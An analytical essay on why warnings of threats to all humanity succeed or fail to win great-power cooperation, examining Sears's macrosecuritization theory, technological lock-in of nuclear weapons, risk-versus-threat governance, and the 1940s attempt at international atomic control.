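A state can prefer the race without being reckless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that people who see a conflict as a struggle for existence may rationally prefer a 10 percent chance of human extinction to a 99 percent chance of losing a war. *Economics for the Global Economic Order* (2023) calls similar equilibria an "epic fail" and holds that great-power rivalry has made them worse. It argues that national security policy concentrates on rare, extreme dangers, which deserve weight, but that letting these concerns dominate need not make the world or the nation safer.

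In the example, each state decides once, without knowing what its rival will choose, whereas real governments can watch each other, reverse course and punish cheating. Inspection would help by raising *p* directly. Missile silos are easier to inspect than laboratories, which is one reason to expect agreement on some technologies and not on others even if the rivalry stays the same.

### Ten attempts, but fewer dangers

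Sears surveyed ten attempts to securitize a threat on behalf of humanity. Four count as at least partial successes, in which the great powers came to agree that the threat required extraordinary action. These concerned the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that soot from a nuclear war would cause. The six failures concerned the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and artificial intelligence. Haydn Belfield's tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023) describes the cases in Sears's dissertation in much the same way but does not mention the ozone layer.

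Four out of ten is a better record than the dissertation's title might suggest, but the count is open to argument. Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge and had hoped to bring Sears there, doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes, since the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons program ever. The Convention was an agreement, but it is hard to see how it was sufficient to make humankind secure, as Sears's own definition of success requires.

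Belfield also proposed adding the US-Soviet limits on ballistic missile defenses, which he considered an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Moving one case and adding another would make the total four successes out of eleven, but the total matters less than how easily it can be changed.

The great powers did not prohibit nuclear weapons, but this counts as a failure only if prohibition would have made humanity safer. *Why a nuclear weapons ban would threaten, not save, humanity* (2024), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that it would not, because nuclear deterrence helps to prevent a war among China, Russia, the United States and their allies. Such a war would wreck the cooperation that humanity needs against other dangers. The article supports measures to reduce nuclear risk and opposes only quick and complete abolition. Whether it is right depends on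 how long deterrence can go on working, which nobody knows. But if it is right, a government that refused to sign a ban may have served humanity's interests, whatever its reasons.

Sears's ten cases may also be too few to prove much. Four are about nuclear weapons and two are about the climate, so the ten involve only six separate dangers, and the same few governments appear in nearly all of them. Sears knew how most of the cases had ended when he chose his three conditions, and because those conditions can imply different outcomes, it is not hard to find one that fits. Uchaev and Kvartalnov make a related complaint that existing explanations of macrosecuritization failure are ad hoc.

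In Sears's defense, securitization scholars had mostly studied successes, which can't show on their own why warnings fail. The overlap among the nuclear cases is also useful, because two succeeded and two failed over the same weapon, so the horror of nuclear war can't by itself explain why governments agreed in some cases and not in others. Still, the evidence for the theory would be stronger if it had predicted a result before anyone knew it. Of the cases that had not ended when Sears wrote, he examined artificial intelligence most closely, and it offers the best chance of such a test.

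### The realist objection

Realists hold that states must rely on their own power because no government stands above them. They can accept nearly everything in Sears's histories and still reject his explanation. In their view, a government calls its rival a threat because the rival is a threat. The balance of power shapes what governments say, and different words would have led to the same outcome. Sears's account is open to this objection because the stability of the distribution of power is one of his own conditions. If that condition determines both the narrative and the outcome, the narrative doesn't explain the outcome.

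The Soviet Union and the United States remained enemies from the late 1940s until the end of the 1980s. During that time they failed to agree on abolishing nuclear weapons, but they agreed to limit their spread and to ban biological weapons. Because the outcomes differed while the rivalry lasted, rivalry alone is not enough to defeat a macrosecuritization.

Realists can reasonably answer that the agreements that succeeded required little of the most powerful states. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons mainly restrained countries that did not have them. Protecting the ozone layer meant replacing some industrial chemicals that no great power depended on for its rank. International control of atomic energy, by contrast, would have taken the most powerful weapon in the world from the only country that had it. Realists conclude that great powers agree when an agreement does little to weaken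 them relative to one another, and afterwards describe it as a service to humanity. This explanation is simpler than Sears's theory and fits several of the cases about as well.

The rivalry view fits Belfield's missile-defense example less well. Each side accepted limits on its ability to protect its own cities from the other's missiles, which is odd if the rival is the whole problem. A realist can rightly reply that the limits kept deterrence working and that each side still relied on its power to destroy the other. But it is not obvious that a country is safer when its enemy can destroy it, and someone had to persuade governments of this. If governments had to be persuaded, then how people describe a danger has some influence on what governments do.

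It is harder to say how much influence rivalry has. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyzes twenty-five American statements by government agencies, technical organizations and the media. It finds that some name concrete adversaries and justify extraordinary measures, while others treat the technology as a risk for ordinary regulation to manage. It also finds tension between treating AI as a national security matter and portraying it as a threat to all of humanity. People in one country, facing the same rivalry, can therefore describe the same technology in several ways, which suggests that the rivalry does not dictate what they say. The analysis does not show that any of these accounts changed a decision.

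Showing that would require a case in which a government changed its account of the danger before its interests changed, and then changed its policy. Without such a case, the most plausible position seems to be that framing matters when a government's confidence in its rival is near the threshold it needs. If a government needs to be 71 percent confident and is 65 percent confident, a persuasive scientist or a frightening report might raise its confidence enough. If it is 20 percent confident, probably nothing anyone says will help until the relationship improves.

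### Weapons that outgrew national defense

Sears's 2021 article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, answers the realists without relying on narratives. It argues that the means of destruction have changed so much that realism's advice no longer achieves its purpose.

The argument is modelled on Marx's, with destruction in place of production. Sears began with the "forces of destruction", the material means by which people can do harm. These determine which "modes of protection" can keep anyone safe, and which political units and security doctrines are viable. For example, a castle protected a lord and his tenants as long as attackers had only ladders and catapults. Once attackers had good cannon, the walls stopped protecting anyone, and a lord who kept building them was wasting his money even if he believed they worked.

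Sears thought that nation-states are now in the position of that lord. They protect themselves through war, military force and the balance of power, and they hold that each state must help itself. This assumes that a state can survive while others perish. That assumption fails for threats such as nuclear war, because a state that destroys its enemy may be destroyed by the consequences. Sears called this condition "survival interdependence" and concluded that security is now better understood as the survival of humanity.

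An obvious reply to Sears is that most threats to a nation do not threaten the species. A country can still lose a war, a province or its independence, and national defense helps prevent this. A government that neglected its army for the sake of humankind might be conquered by its neighbors long before any extinction occurred. Sears's argument is strong for weapons whose use would destroy everyone, but weaker for everything else armies do. Unfortunately, the same governments, and often the same officials, have to deal with both kinds of threat.

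The article also leaves open why states haven't noticed, if national defense has stopped working. The lord with the castle could learn from the fate of other castles, but a species can't learn from its own extinction, and each year without a catastrophe makes the old methods look sound. In his dissertation, Sears adds a political reason, which is that the people who benefit from national securitization are well placed to defend it. In another paper, he speculated that intelligent civilizations might generally acquire the means to destroy themselves before they build the political structures to prevent it, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of any.

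### When the national interest favors restraint

The sharp contrast between protecting the nation and protecting humanity is open to question. The states in the invented example care only about themselves. The 1,000 is the deciding state's own loss from a catastrophe, and that state still prefers mutual restraint to every other result. Lewis-Jones likewise observes that the two kinds of security are often intertwined, since a failure to protect humanity would also destroy what national security is meant to protect. An official who cared only about the nation could therefore arrive at Sears's policy.

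*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a case of this sort to the United States about artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. China's security depends partly on American vulnerability to Chinese weapons, and a superintelligence under American control could end that vulnerability. A state that had fallen behind and saw this coming might feel justified in attacking before it was too late. An American race for superintelligence could therefore lead to war between nuclear powers. On this argument, the United States can recognize the danger without giving up its national interests.

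Sears could accept all of this and still say that officials who want what is best for the nation can misjudge it in practice. National securitization, as he used the term, includes both concern for one's own country and the belief that the rival is the main threat. Officials who hold that belief tend to overstate the danger of falling behind and to doubt every sign that the rival would hold back. *Economics for the Global Economic Order* similarly treats zero-sum thinking as an obstacle to better relations in its own right. It suggests that "Third Nations", the states that are not great powers, could be critical in restoring a broader view of security. Such states have a much smaller role in Sears's theory.

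A self-interested case for restraint also depends on what leaders expect their rivals to do. An American president who expected China to discover a race for superintelligence and respond with force would have a strong reason not to start one. If the president instead believed the United States could win the race quickly and in secret, fear of a Chinese attack would be a reason to hurry.

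## The view that dangerous technologies are locked in before the threat is agreed

Some scholars argue that governments come to depend on a dangerous technology before they agree that it threatens everyone, and then get used to the danger. They use this to explain why large nuclear arsenals outlasted the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev made dramatic overtures to the West, partly because he was deeply worried about nuclear war, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. If fear of a rival were the main obstacle to protecting humanity, these events should have removed much of it. Washington and Moscow did cut their arsenals, but each kept enough warheads to destroy the other.

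Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations at the University of Nottingham, made part of this argument in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022). He applied it to Sears's problem in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the *European Journal of International Relations*. Rendall gives two reasons why states built nuclear weapons and still have them. When the weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they endangered all of humanity and whether they called for extraordinary measures. By the time most people recognized the threat, so much had developed around the bomb that it was hard to give up. People also widely believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but far more destructive when one finally comes.

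### Too early to know, too late to change

The technology scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments could still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Rabitz 2025, *A theory of international technology regulation*).

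Nuclear winter fits this description well. At the end of 1945 the United States had only a few bombs, and no alliance had planned its defense around them. Scientists did not identify nuclear winter until the early 1980s. By then the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, which their allies relied on for protection.

Mian and Pelopidas (2022) argue, however, that the leaders who set the world on the path to nuclear weapons understood that it could end in catastrophe. They cite the memorandum that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote for President Truman in April 1945 about the nearly finished bomb. The memorandum would refute the claim that nobody had seen the danger, but Rendall's version of the lock-in view concerns whether people agreed on the danger and the remedy, and he thinks Truman was only half persuaded. Disagreement makes the dilemma harder to escape than ignorance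 would, because people who have the same information can still disagree about what to do.

Rabitz explains why cooperation is hard at the start even among governments that take a danger seriously. Uncertainty leads them to different estimates of what they will lose or gain from a technology. At first, only a few states have the technology and enjoy most of its benefits, while others mainly face the risks, so the two groups want different rules. His example of a technology at this stage is synthetic biology, the redesign of living things. A handful of industrialized countries and China do most of the research. Countries without much capacity want either access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has resisted rules that would burden its industry. So far the result has been mostly non-binding guidance, such as the World Health Organization's guidelines on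 genetically modified mosquitoes.

These obstacles should shrink as knowledge and equipment spread, but by then lock-in has begun. Rabitz illustrates this with nuclear power. States adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. He argues that such treaties mostly gave legal force to existing rules and did little to change their content. The weak early rules are part of the problem, because later negotiators build on them instead of starting again.

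On this account, there may never be a good time to act, but nuclear weapons fit it only in part. They have spread from one state to nine, yet disarmament is no easier to negotiate. Rabitz himself observes that states with the weapons still tend to oppose it, and each new nuclear state is another government that would have to consent. The early obstacle seems to have remained, with lock-in added to it.

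### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Rendall's other reason is that people neglect rare catastrophes, even those that would do enormous damage, because they have no recent experience of them. This is an example of what the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the "tragedy of the uncommons". Rendall thinks the yearly chance of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. If the chance is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

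| Yearly risk | 4 years | 30 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.9% | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 3% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

If the risk of war is 1 percent a year, a president has about a 96 percent chance of completing a four-year term without a war. A president who halved the risk would reduce the chance of war during the term from about 4 percent to 2 percent. Voters could not see that reduction, even though it would be an extraordinary service to humanity.

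Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war, and Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that scholars have given the question little attention. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is limited evidence. If the yearly risk had been 1 percent throughout, the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war would have been about 45 percent. At 0.1 percent, it would have been about 92 percent, so the eighty years favor the lower figure by only about two to one. They are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 percent, which would have left less than a 2 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

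Some prominent defenders of deterrence, including Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman, took the absence of nuclear war as evidence that deterrence is reliable. Rendall compares this confidence with NASA's before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when a run of successful flights had made officials more relaxed about small design flaws.

Rendall goes further and says that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing changes. That conclusion may not hold if the risk keeps falling. If the annual risk started at 1 percent and fell by 2 percent of its value each year, to 0.98 percent in the second year and so on, the chance of a war ever happening would be only about 39 percent. Rendall accepts the general point, since he hopes that humanity can drive the risk low enough to get through the next few centuries. The arithmetic shows that a steady risk is intolerable over the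 long term, but it doesn't settle whether the best way to lower the risk is to abolish the weapons or to manage them better.

### Why each generation might take the gamble

Rendall calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people alive now get most of the benefits, while later generations bear most of the expected harm. He takes the term from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who applied it to fossil fuels.

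An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, the chance of a conventional war between great powers would be 2 percent a year, roughly the rate Rendall gives for modern history. If such a war would do 20 units of harm to the people then alive, their expected harm is 0.4 units a year. With nuclear weapons, there is instead a 1 percent yearly chance of a nuclear war that would do them 30 units of harm, so their expected harm is 0.3 units a year. People who count only their own losses will keep the weapons. But if a nuclear war would also do 500 units of harm to later generations, the total expected harm is 5.3 units a year, far more than the 0.4 without the weapons. People born fifty years from now will face the same yearly figures, and if they too count only their own losses, they will make the same choice, a pattern that can continue until a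 nuclear war happens.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* finds the same danger in climate engineering, and possibly in artificial intelligence. If governments sprayed sulphates into the upper atmosphere to hold temperatures down, they would have to keep doing it. A war or a pandemic might eventually stop them, and the suppressed warming could then arrive very quickly. The chance of such an interruption in any one year might be low enough for governments to go on burning fossil fuels.

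The surveys Rendall collects complicate the idea of a selfish gamble, because many people do not expect to escape. American polling in the 1980s implied that people gave themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50 percent. Between 75 and 80 percent of Russians surveyed in 2015, 2016 and 2018 said a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would lead to human extinction.

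These answers are hard to reconcile with the common psychological explanation that people underestimate rare disasters. A yearly risk of 1 percent comes to about 39 percent over fifty years, so the Americans surveyed in 2018 were at least as pessimistic as Rendall. They seem to lack urgency and any belief that something can be done. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common explanation was that it was a worry for the distant future. In one study of University of New Hampshire students, 44 percent thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000. Only 12 percent were involved in anything directly related to the arms race, while more than half were involved in other social and political causes.

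Americans and Russians tend to see general nuclear disarmament as desirable but not feasible, largely because they think other countries would block it. Americans who see a greater threat of attack are more likely to want to keep nuclear weapons, so stronger warnings may increase support for the arsenal rather than produce restraint.

Polls on this subject call for some caution. Fears of terrorism probably affected the 2018 American answers, and asking people about a danger can make them anxious. In one European study, 80 percent at least partly agreed that nuclear war frightened them, but 39 percent at least partly agreed that they had never seriously worried about it. Still, the surveys suggest that much of the public accepts the claim of an existential threat without demanding extraordinary measures, so disbelief is probably not the main problem.

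The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* makes almost the opposite complaint, that the United States has given the nuclear danger too much attention and money and lost too many lives over it. It particularly criticizes aggressive American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Both complaints could be right. Rendall notes that many people fear nuclear weapons in the hands of "rogue states" more than they fear the American and Russian arsenals, although only the large arsenals could threaten civilization.

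### Living as though the danger had no end

Uchaev and Kvartalnov look for the cause in how governments think about time. Anyone who warns of extinction is saying that human history could end, while the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that it will go on indefinitely. Such a warning therefore challenges the system, even if the speaker wants only a treaty. They argue that this is why officials tend to "eternalize" such dangers. One example, though not one they give, is NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. If every nuclear power took that position, the weapons would never be eliminated.

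The case of atomic control in the 1940s poses a problem for the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to control early on. If officials already treated the bomb as permanent before there were large arsenals to protect, those arsenals cannot have been the reason. The early period may have offered less chance of control than the dilemma suggests.

Lewis-Jones thinks nuclear states have grown attached to the routine of deterrence. He draws on the concept of ontological security, a stable sense of who one is, as distinct from physical safety. On this view, when a government has described its country for decades as a nuclear power facing a particular enemy, that description becomes part of the national identity. Disarming would upset that identity even if it made the country safer. He quotes Jennifer Mitzen's remark that "conflict may benefit a state's identity even as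 it threatens its body".

He infers that nuclear states cannot really be pursuing survival, because deterrence puts their survival at risk. This does not follow, since a government may know that deterrence could fail and still think that disarming beside an armed rival would be worse. Identity is more useful for explaining why governments refuse steps that would require little sacrifice. Rendall gives one possible example, the failure to take missiles off high alert, but military planners would say that high alert protects the missiles from a surprise attack. To show that habit kept the missiles on high alert, a historian would need evidence that officials did not believe it protected them.

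### Lock-in or rivalry?

The lock-in view has an advantage in explaining why large arsenals survived the 1990s, when the fear that had justified them was at its weakest. It also helps explain some agreements that the superpowers reached while they were still enemies. The bans on nuclear weapons in Antarctica, in orbit and on the seabed all covered places where neither side had an established force. Realists can fairly say that the superpowers gave up little, but the lock-in view predicts that too, since they acted early, before they had much to give up.

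This view is weaker at explaining the deepest cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals, which came after four decades of entrenchment. By then the relationship between the two governments had changed, which fits the rivalry view. Entrenchment can evidently be reversed, at least in part. The passage of time alone also cannot explain why countries replaced the ozone-damaging chemicals built into refrigerators all over the world. The cost of the alternative made a great difference in that case.

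The two explanations probably work together. In the example of the two racing states, a government would hold back only if it was confident enough that its rival would too. Once its alliances and war plans depend on a weapon, it loses more by giving the weapon up alone, so it needs more confidence before it will take that risk. Lock-in would then make opportunities for agreement rarer, and relations between the great powers would largely determine when they arise.

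### The case that the bargain is a good one

Defenders of deterrence can accept the arithmetic and still think the weapons are worth having. An opinion piece in Quillette argues that the prospect of mutual destruction played a critical part in the long peace after 1945, and that this peace led to decades of unprecedented prosperity. Defense Priorities' *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* acknowledges that more accurate weapons and risk-taking by Russia and North Korea are reasons for concern, but warns that looking only at these changes makes the present nuclear age seem less stable than it is.

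The benefit is less certain than this suggests. Rendall notes that great-power wars have been so rare in modern times that their absence since 1945 could be chance. He also objects to the time scale on which defenders compare harms and benefits. If the Soviet Union had overrun the United States, communist rule might have lasted a few decades, whereas the effects of a large nuclear war could be permanent. He suggests it is as though Athens and Sparta had risked destroying much of the planet to deter each other.

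Rendall nevertheless concedes that the weapons may be a good bet for the people who now possess them. He thinks advocates of disarmament should admit a real conflict of interest between generations. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for people alive today in the nuclear states and much weaker for everyone else, including people in countries without the weapons, who share the danger without having chosen it.

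A better defense would be that deterrence buys time. Rendall comes close to accepting this, since he wants policies that will keep the peace long enough for nuclear weapons to become obsolete. But buying time helps only if the yearly risk falls, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. *Framing the Bomb* describes a "Third Nuclear Age", beginning with the collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, in which arms control agreements are breaking down and tensions are rising. Lewis-Jones cites a wargame about an American war with China over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. The result is not reassuring, though it doesn't estimate the real probability, because players in a game may not act as presidents would.

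Rendall suggests that, in the meantime, governments should explore smaller arsenals and different ways of using them, so that if deterrence fails, the war will not cause a nuclear winter. They could do this without first agreeing to give up deterrence, so it may be one of the few ways to greatly reduce the danger that are still possible under lock-in.

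## The view that catastrophic dangers are better governed as risks than as threats

If a nuclear state shrank its arsenal until a war could no longer cause a nuclear winter, humanity would be more likely to survive a war, even though no enemy had been defeated and war was still possible. Such policies fit badly into securitization theory, which expects a declared threat and an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argues that they belong to a different kind of politics, which he calls riskification. If he is right, some warnings that seem to have failed may have failed only as calls for an emergency.

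### Direct causes and the conditions behind them

Corry was answering scholars who held that risk had become the new security. They argued that governments had stretched securitization to cover dangers that were hypothetical or less than existential, and had made exceptional measures permanent. Corry thinks this confuses securitizing a danger with calling it a risk, which is also a speech act but follows different rules and leads to a different kind of policy.

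A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army about to cross a border. A risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, which for the same border might include a disputed province, a weak line of forts and an economy that depends on one railway. Repairing the forts makes any invasion less likely or less damaging, rather than stopping a particular army. Corry calls addressing such conditions "second-order" security politics and says that it promotes long-term precautionary governance.

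Much of the effort in governing risks goes into changing the referent object itself. Judge and Maltby (2017), in *European Energy Union?*, quote Corry's expectation that riskification will lead to "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability and boosting governance-capacity". This is attractive when the referent object is humanity, which has no outside enemy to unite against, because people can repair their own weaknesses without agreeing on whom to blame.

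The first three rows of the table below follow the contrast between threats and risks in *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann, 2013). The last two are inferences from what each approach requires.

| | Securitization | Riskification |
|---|---|---|
| What to act on | The direct cause of harm, usually an identifiable one | The conditions that make harm possible, including the referent object's own weaknesses |
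| Time horizon | Short, because the danger is imminent | Long, because the danger is uncertain and may never arrive |
| Measures | Eliminating the threat or defending against it, outside the normal rules if necessary | Precaution and resilience, usually through permanent programs |
| Who decides | Leaders who gain emergency powers when an audience accepts the claim | Regulators and expert advisers, under ordinary law |
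| What counts as success | The threat is gone and the emergency can end | The danger stays at a tolerable level while the work continues |

Whether governments describe a danger as a risk or a threat can affect whether they cooperate. Judge and Maltby compared the British and Polish governments, which both treated their gas supplies as a security concern, and found that the British described a risk and the Poles a threat. The European Commission had used fears about supply to argue for a common energy policy, and Judge and Maltby conclude that the difference between the two governments limited how far such a policy could go. Governments that agree a danger is serious may still fail to cooperate, because one wants protection from a particular supplier and another wants a system that can cope with any interruption.

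### One pathogen, handled both ways

Suppose a government learns that a small group is altering a virus to make it spread more easily, and plans to release it. If the government securitizes the danger, the president announces that the nation's survival is at stake. Police raid houses without the usual warrants, soldiers close the borders, and scientists rush to make a vaccine against that one strain. Once the government has caught the group and destroyed the virus, it has succeeded and the special powers can lapse.

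Riskification can begin before anyone knows of a group planning a biological attack. Officials ask who can buy made-to-order DNA, which laboratories could alter a virus, and how long a new disease would spread before a hospital noticed it. They license the laboratories, test sewage for unfamiliar viruses, pay factories to stay ready to make new vaccines, and require DNA sellers to check their orders. Much of this would also help against a laboratory accident or a natural epidemic, where there is no plotter to arrest, but officials can never declare the danger over.

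The better approach depends on how concentrated the danger is. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, ten groups can each release a pathogen. The government can either find and stop one of them or screen DNA orders, which halves every group's chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one release in a year is one minus the product of the groups' chances of not releasing anything.

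| Yearly chance of at least one release | No action | Stop one group | Screen all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups at 1 percent each | 9.6% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| One group at 50 percent, nine at 1 percent | 54% | 8.6% (if it is the dangerous one) | 28% |

When the danger is spread evenly, stopping one group achieves little and screening halves the total. When one group accounts for most of the danger, finding that group is far better than screening. A sensible government would do both, but its budget is limited and it often does not know which row of the table applies. Biotechnology looks more like the first row, since the relevant skills are spreading. Nuclear weapons are closer to the second, because a few governments hold nearly all the warheads, so riskification is less attractive there.

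### Quiet success and quiet neglect

Successfully riskifying a danger produces no emergency measures, so a researcher who looks for such measures in the historical record may record a failure. According to Oels (2012), the Copenhagen School concluded that the securitization of climate change had failed because no extraordinary measures followed. This did not alarm the school, which feared that emergency rule would bypass democratic procedures. In European energy policy, too, the verdict can depend on what researchers look for. Judge and Maltby report that the few studies to apply securitization theory to it disagreed about whether securitization had succeeded. *European Union Energy Policy in the 21st Century* argues that the result was a successful riskification, in which the Commission had consistently presented dependence on imports as a risk since the early 2000s.

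Sears's list of ten attempts has no obvious place for a danger that shrank under decades of routine regulation, because his successes all involved agreement on extraordinary action. Such regulation would still have reduced the danger, which is what matters to the people at risk.

A government that manages a danger as a risk takes no emergency measures, but neither does one that neglects it. A government can publish a biosecurity strategy, appoint a committee, mark the danger amber on a chart and change nothing else. A few years without a catastrophe do little to help an observer tell the two governments apart, since both would probably have them.

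It is more useful to look at whether anything besides the paperwork has changed that would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. In the pathogen example, one could ask whether sellers have refused any DNA orders and whether any laboratory has lost its license. If an exercise showed that hospitals would run out of masks in a week, one could check whether they had more masks the following year. Spending that continues after newspapers have lost interest is a good sign. So is a limit that officials set in advance, together with a statement of what they will shut down if the danger exceeds it. The limit helps manage the danger only if the government keeps to it when doing so is inconvenient.

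It also matters whose risk the managers are reducing. Taeger and Beunza (2026), in *Troubled ontologies*, cite studies which found that financial actors had recast climate change as "climate risk" and so fitted it to their own concepts and needs. A bank, for example, might examine its exposure to floods and stop lending to farmers beside a river. The bank would be safer, but the river would flood just as often and the farmers would have less money for defenses. Some scholars doubt that climate change can be governed this way. Taeger and Beunza reply that these doubts assume markets will stay as they are, and that defining climate risk may itself be changing them.

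Risk language can even accompany a greater willingness to take chances. Van Den Meerssche and Gordon, in *'A new normative architecture'*, studied the World Bank and found new management routines with heightened "risk appetites". Staff had begun to treat risk as something to work with, not only as a limit on what the Bank could do. This may be reasonable for a development bank, which can recover from a bad loan, but a laboratory that took the same attitude toward a virus capable of causing a pandemic would be risking other people's lives.

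### Do the two kinds of politics stay apart?

Judge and Maltby use Corry's distinction between risks and threats but admit that it may be too sharp. It treats "risk" as having one fixed logic, although cultures construct risks differently and people argue over them. It also leaves open whether a risk can intensify into a threat. Officials do mix the two. *Preparing the French military to a warming world* finds that French officers used climate change to add urgency to existing accounts of migration and armed conflict, while also taking a risk-based approach to prevention.

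Von Lucke and colleagues had already allowed for such mixtures in 2013. They describe threat and risk as the ends of a continuum, which is useful for comparing arguments even though few sit exactly at either end. In their example, officials may call a nuclear terrorist plot a "risk" and yet regard it as so catastrophic that they must prevent it at any cost. If they then resort to illegal kidnapping and detention at Guantanamo, they have moved from risk to security, even if they still call the plot a risk.

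Dangers to the whole species make this slide more likely, because almost any precaution seems justified when the alternative is extinction. Hobson and Corry warn that attaching risk to the survival of humanity could produce a deeper and wider securitization than anyone had wanted. Treating a danger as a threat at least limits emergency powers to something identifiable, while treating it as a risk can extend them to whatever makes the danger possible. For an engineered pathogen, that includes ordinary knowledge of biology, so a government determined to secure itself might have to watch every biologist. Hobson and Corry find this tendency in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which in their view leads to surveillance of the whole planet and policing of people before they have done anything.

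This is a serious objection to treating extinction as a risk while keeping the emergency powers that go with a threat. It is weaker against riskification as Corry defined it, since licensing laboratories under ordinary law does not require watching everyone. But officials could still combine risk management with emergency powers, and the larger the catastrophe they have in mind, the more tempted they will be to do so.

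### Power in the hands of experts

Even without emergency powers, riskification can move decisions away from the public, because somebody has to decide what level of danger is tolerable. Suppose an agency accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a virus will escape from a laboratory. The agency is deciding how much danger other people should bear for the sake of the research, even though the figure looks technical. A neighbor who would rather not have the laboratory at all may find that the agency will listen only to complaints about its risk model. Von Lucke and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that risk language is always preferable to security language.

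A defender can answer that people have more ways to object to ordinary regulation than to emergency measures. They can demand a hearing, sue the agency or elect a legislature that will change the rule. This answer is good when the agency publishes its assumptions but poor when the research is secret, as work on dangerous pathogens may well be. And people in a country without such laboratories share the danger but have no vote on the rule.

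### Events without a record

Risk management developed around losses that happen often enough to be counted. Von Lucke and colleagues observe that risks are typically insurable, while threats are not, because they lead to destruction. An insurer needs many policyholders, most of whom will not suffer a loss in the same year. Extinction would kill them all at once, leaving nobody to pay or receive a claim. By this standard, extinction resembles a threat, even if it is distant and uncertain.

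Officials can sometimes choose between precautions without knowing the exact probability of an attack. If screening DNA orders would halve the chance of an attack, and another measure at the same cost would cut it by only a tenth, screening is the better choice whether the chance is high or low. But how much to spend does depend on the probability. Suppose a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage. Halving a yearly chance of 2 percent would be worth $100 billion a year, and halving a chance of 0.002 percent would be worth $100 million. A program that costs $1 billion a year would be worth its cost only in the first case, and experts might honestly disagree about which case is correct.

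Some scholars make a harsher version of this objection about nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones cites scholars who reject nuclear "risk reduction" entirely, and he argues that confidence in deterrence rests on the assumption that people can manage the danger. That assumption deserves suspicion, but rejecting every partial measure goes too far. A smaller arsenal would do less damage if deterrence failed, even if nobody could say how likely failure was. The critics would be right to reject measures that mainly reassured people and so made them willing to keep the weapons longer.

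### Dangers that arrive quickly

Long-term management is badly suited to the first weeks of an epidemic. If a new disease has infected 100 people and the number doubles every three days, about 100,000 people will have caught it after a month. An agency that spent the month on consultation, in line with good regulatory practice, would have lost its best chance to contain the outbreak.

The reply is that slow preparation makes a quick response possible. Sewage tests can reveal the disease when there are only 100 cases, and a factory that has been kept ready can start making vaccine at once. On this view, governments should riskify the danger for years and securitize it only when it arrives, because they will then have much less to improvise. This argument is persuasive for epidemics, because each government can declare its own emergency, as governments did against COVID-19. If a danger required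 a single worldwide response within days, governments would also have to agree beforehand on who could order that response.

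## Whether the atomic bomb could have been put under international control

In December 1946 a United Nations commission voted for a plan to take atomic weapons away from every country, including the United States, the only one that had them. The plan was never carried out, and Nathan Sears counted the attempt among his six failures of macrosecuritization. The case is a useful test of the rival explanations because it came so early, when there were very few bombs, the great powers had just fought a war as allies, and the new United Nations offered a forum to anyone who claimed to speak for mankind.

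### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the Anglo-American bomb project had advanced. He expected the wartime allies to race one another for such weapons unless they agreed on control first. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and suggested to both that the United States tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiations (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

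Bohr later published parts of his wartime memoranda in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). In the memorandum for Roosevelt, he warned that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security", which makes humanity the referent object. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he wrote that safety from secret preparations would "demand extraordinary measures", by which he meant that governments would have to open every major industrial and military enterprise to international control. He also argued that an offer made before the bomb existed might be taken as friendly advice, but once preparations were far advanced it would look like coercion, and no great power would give in to that.

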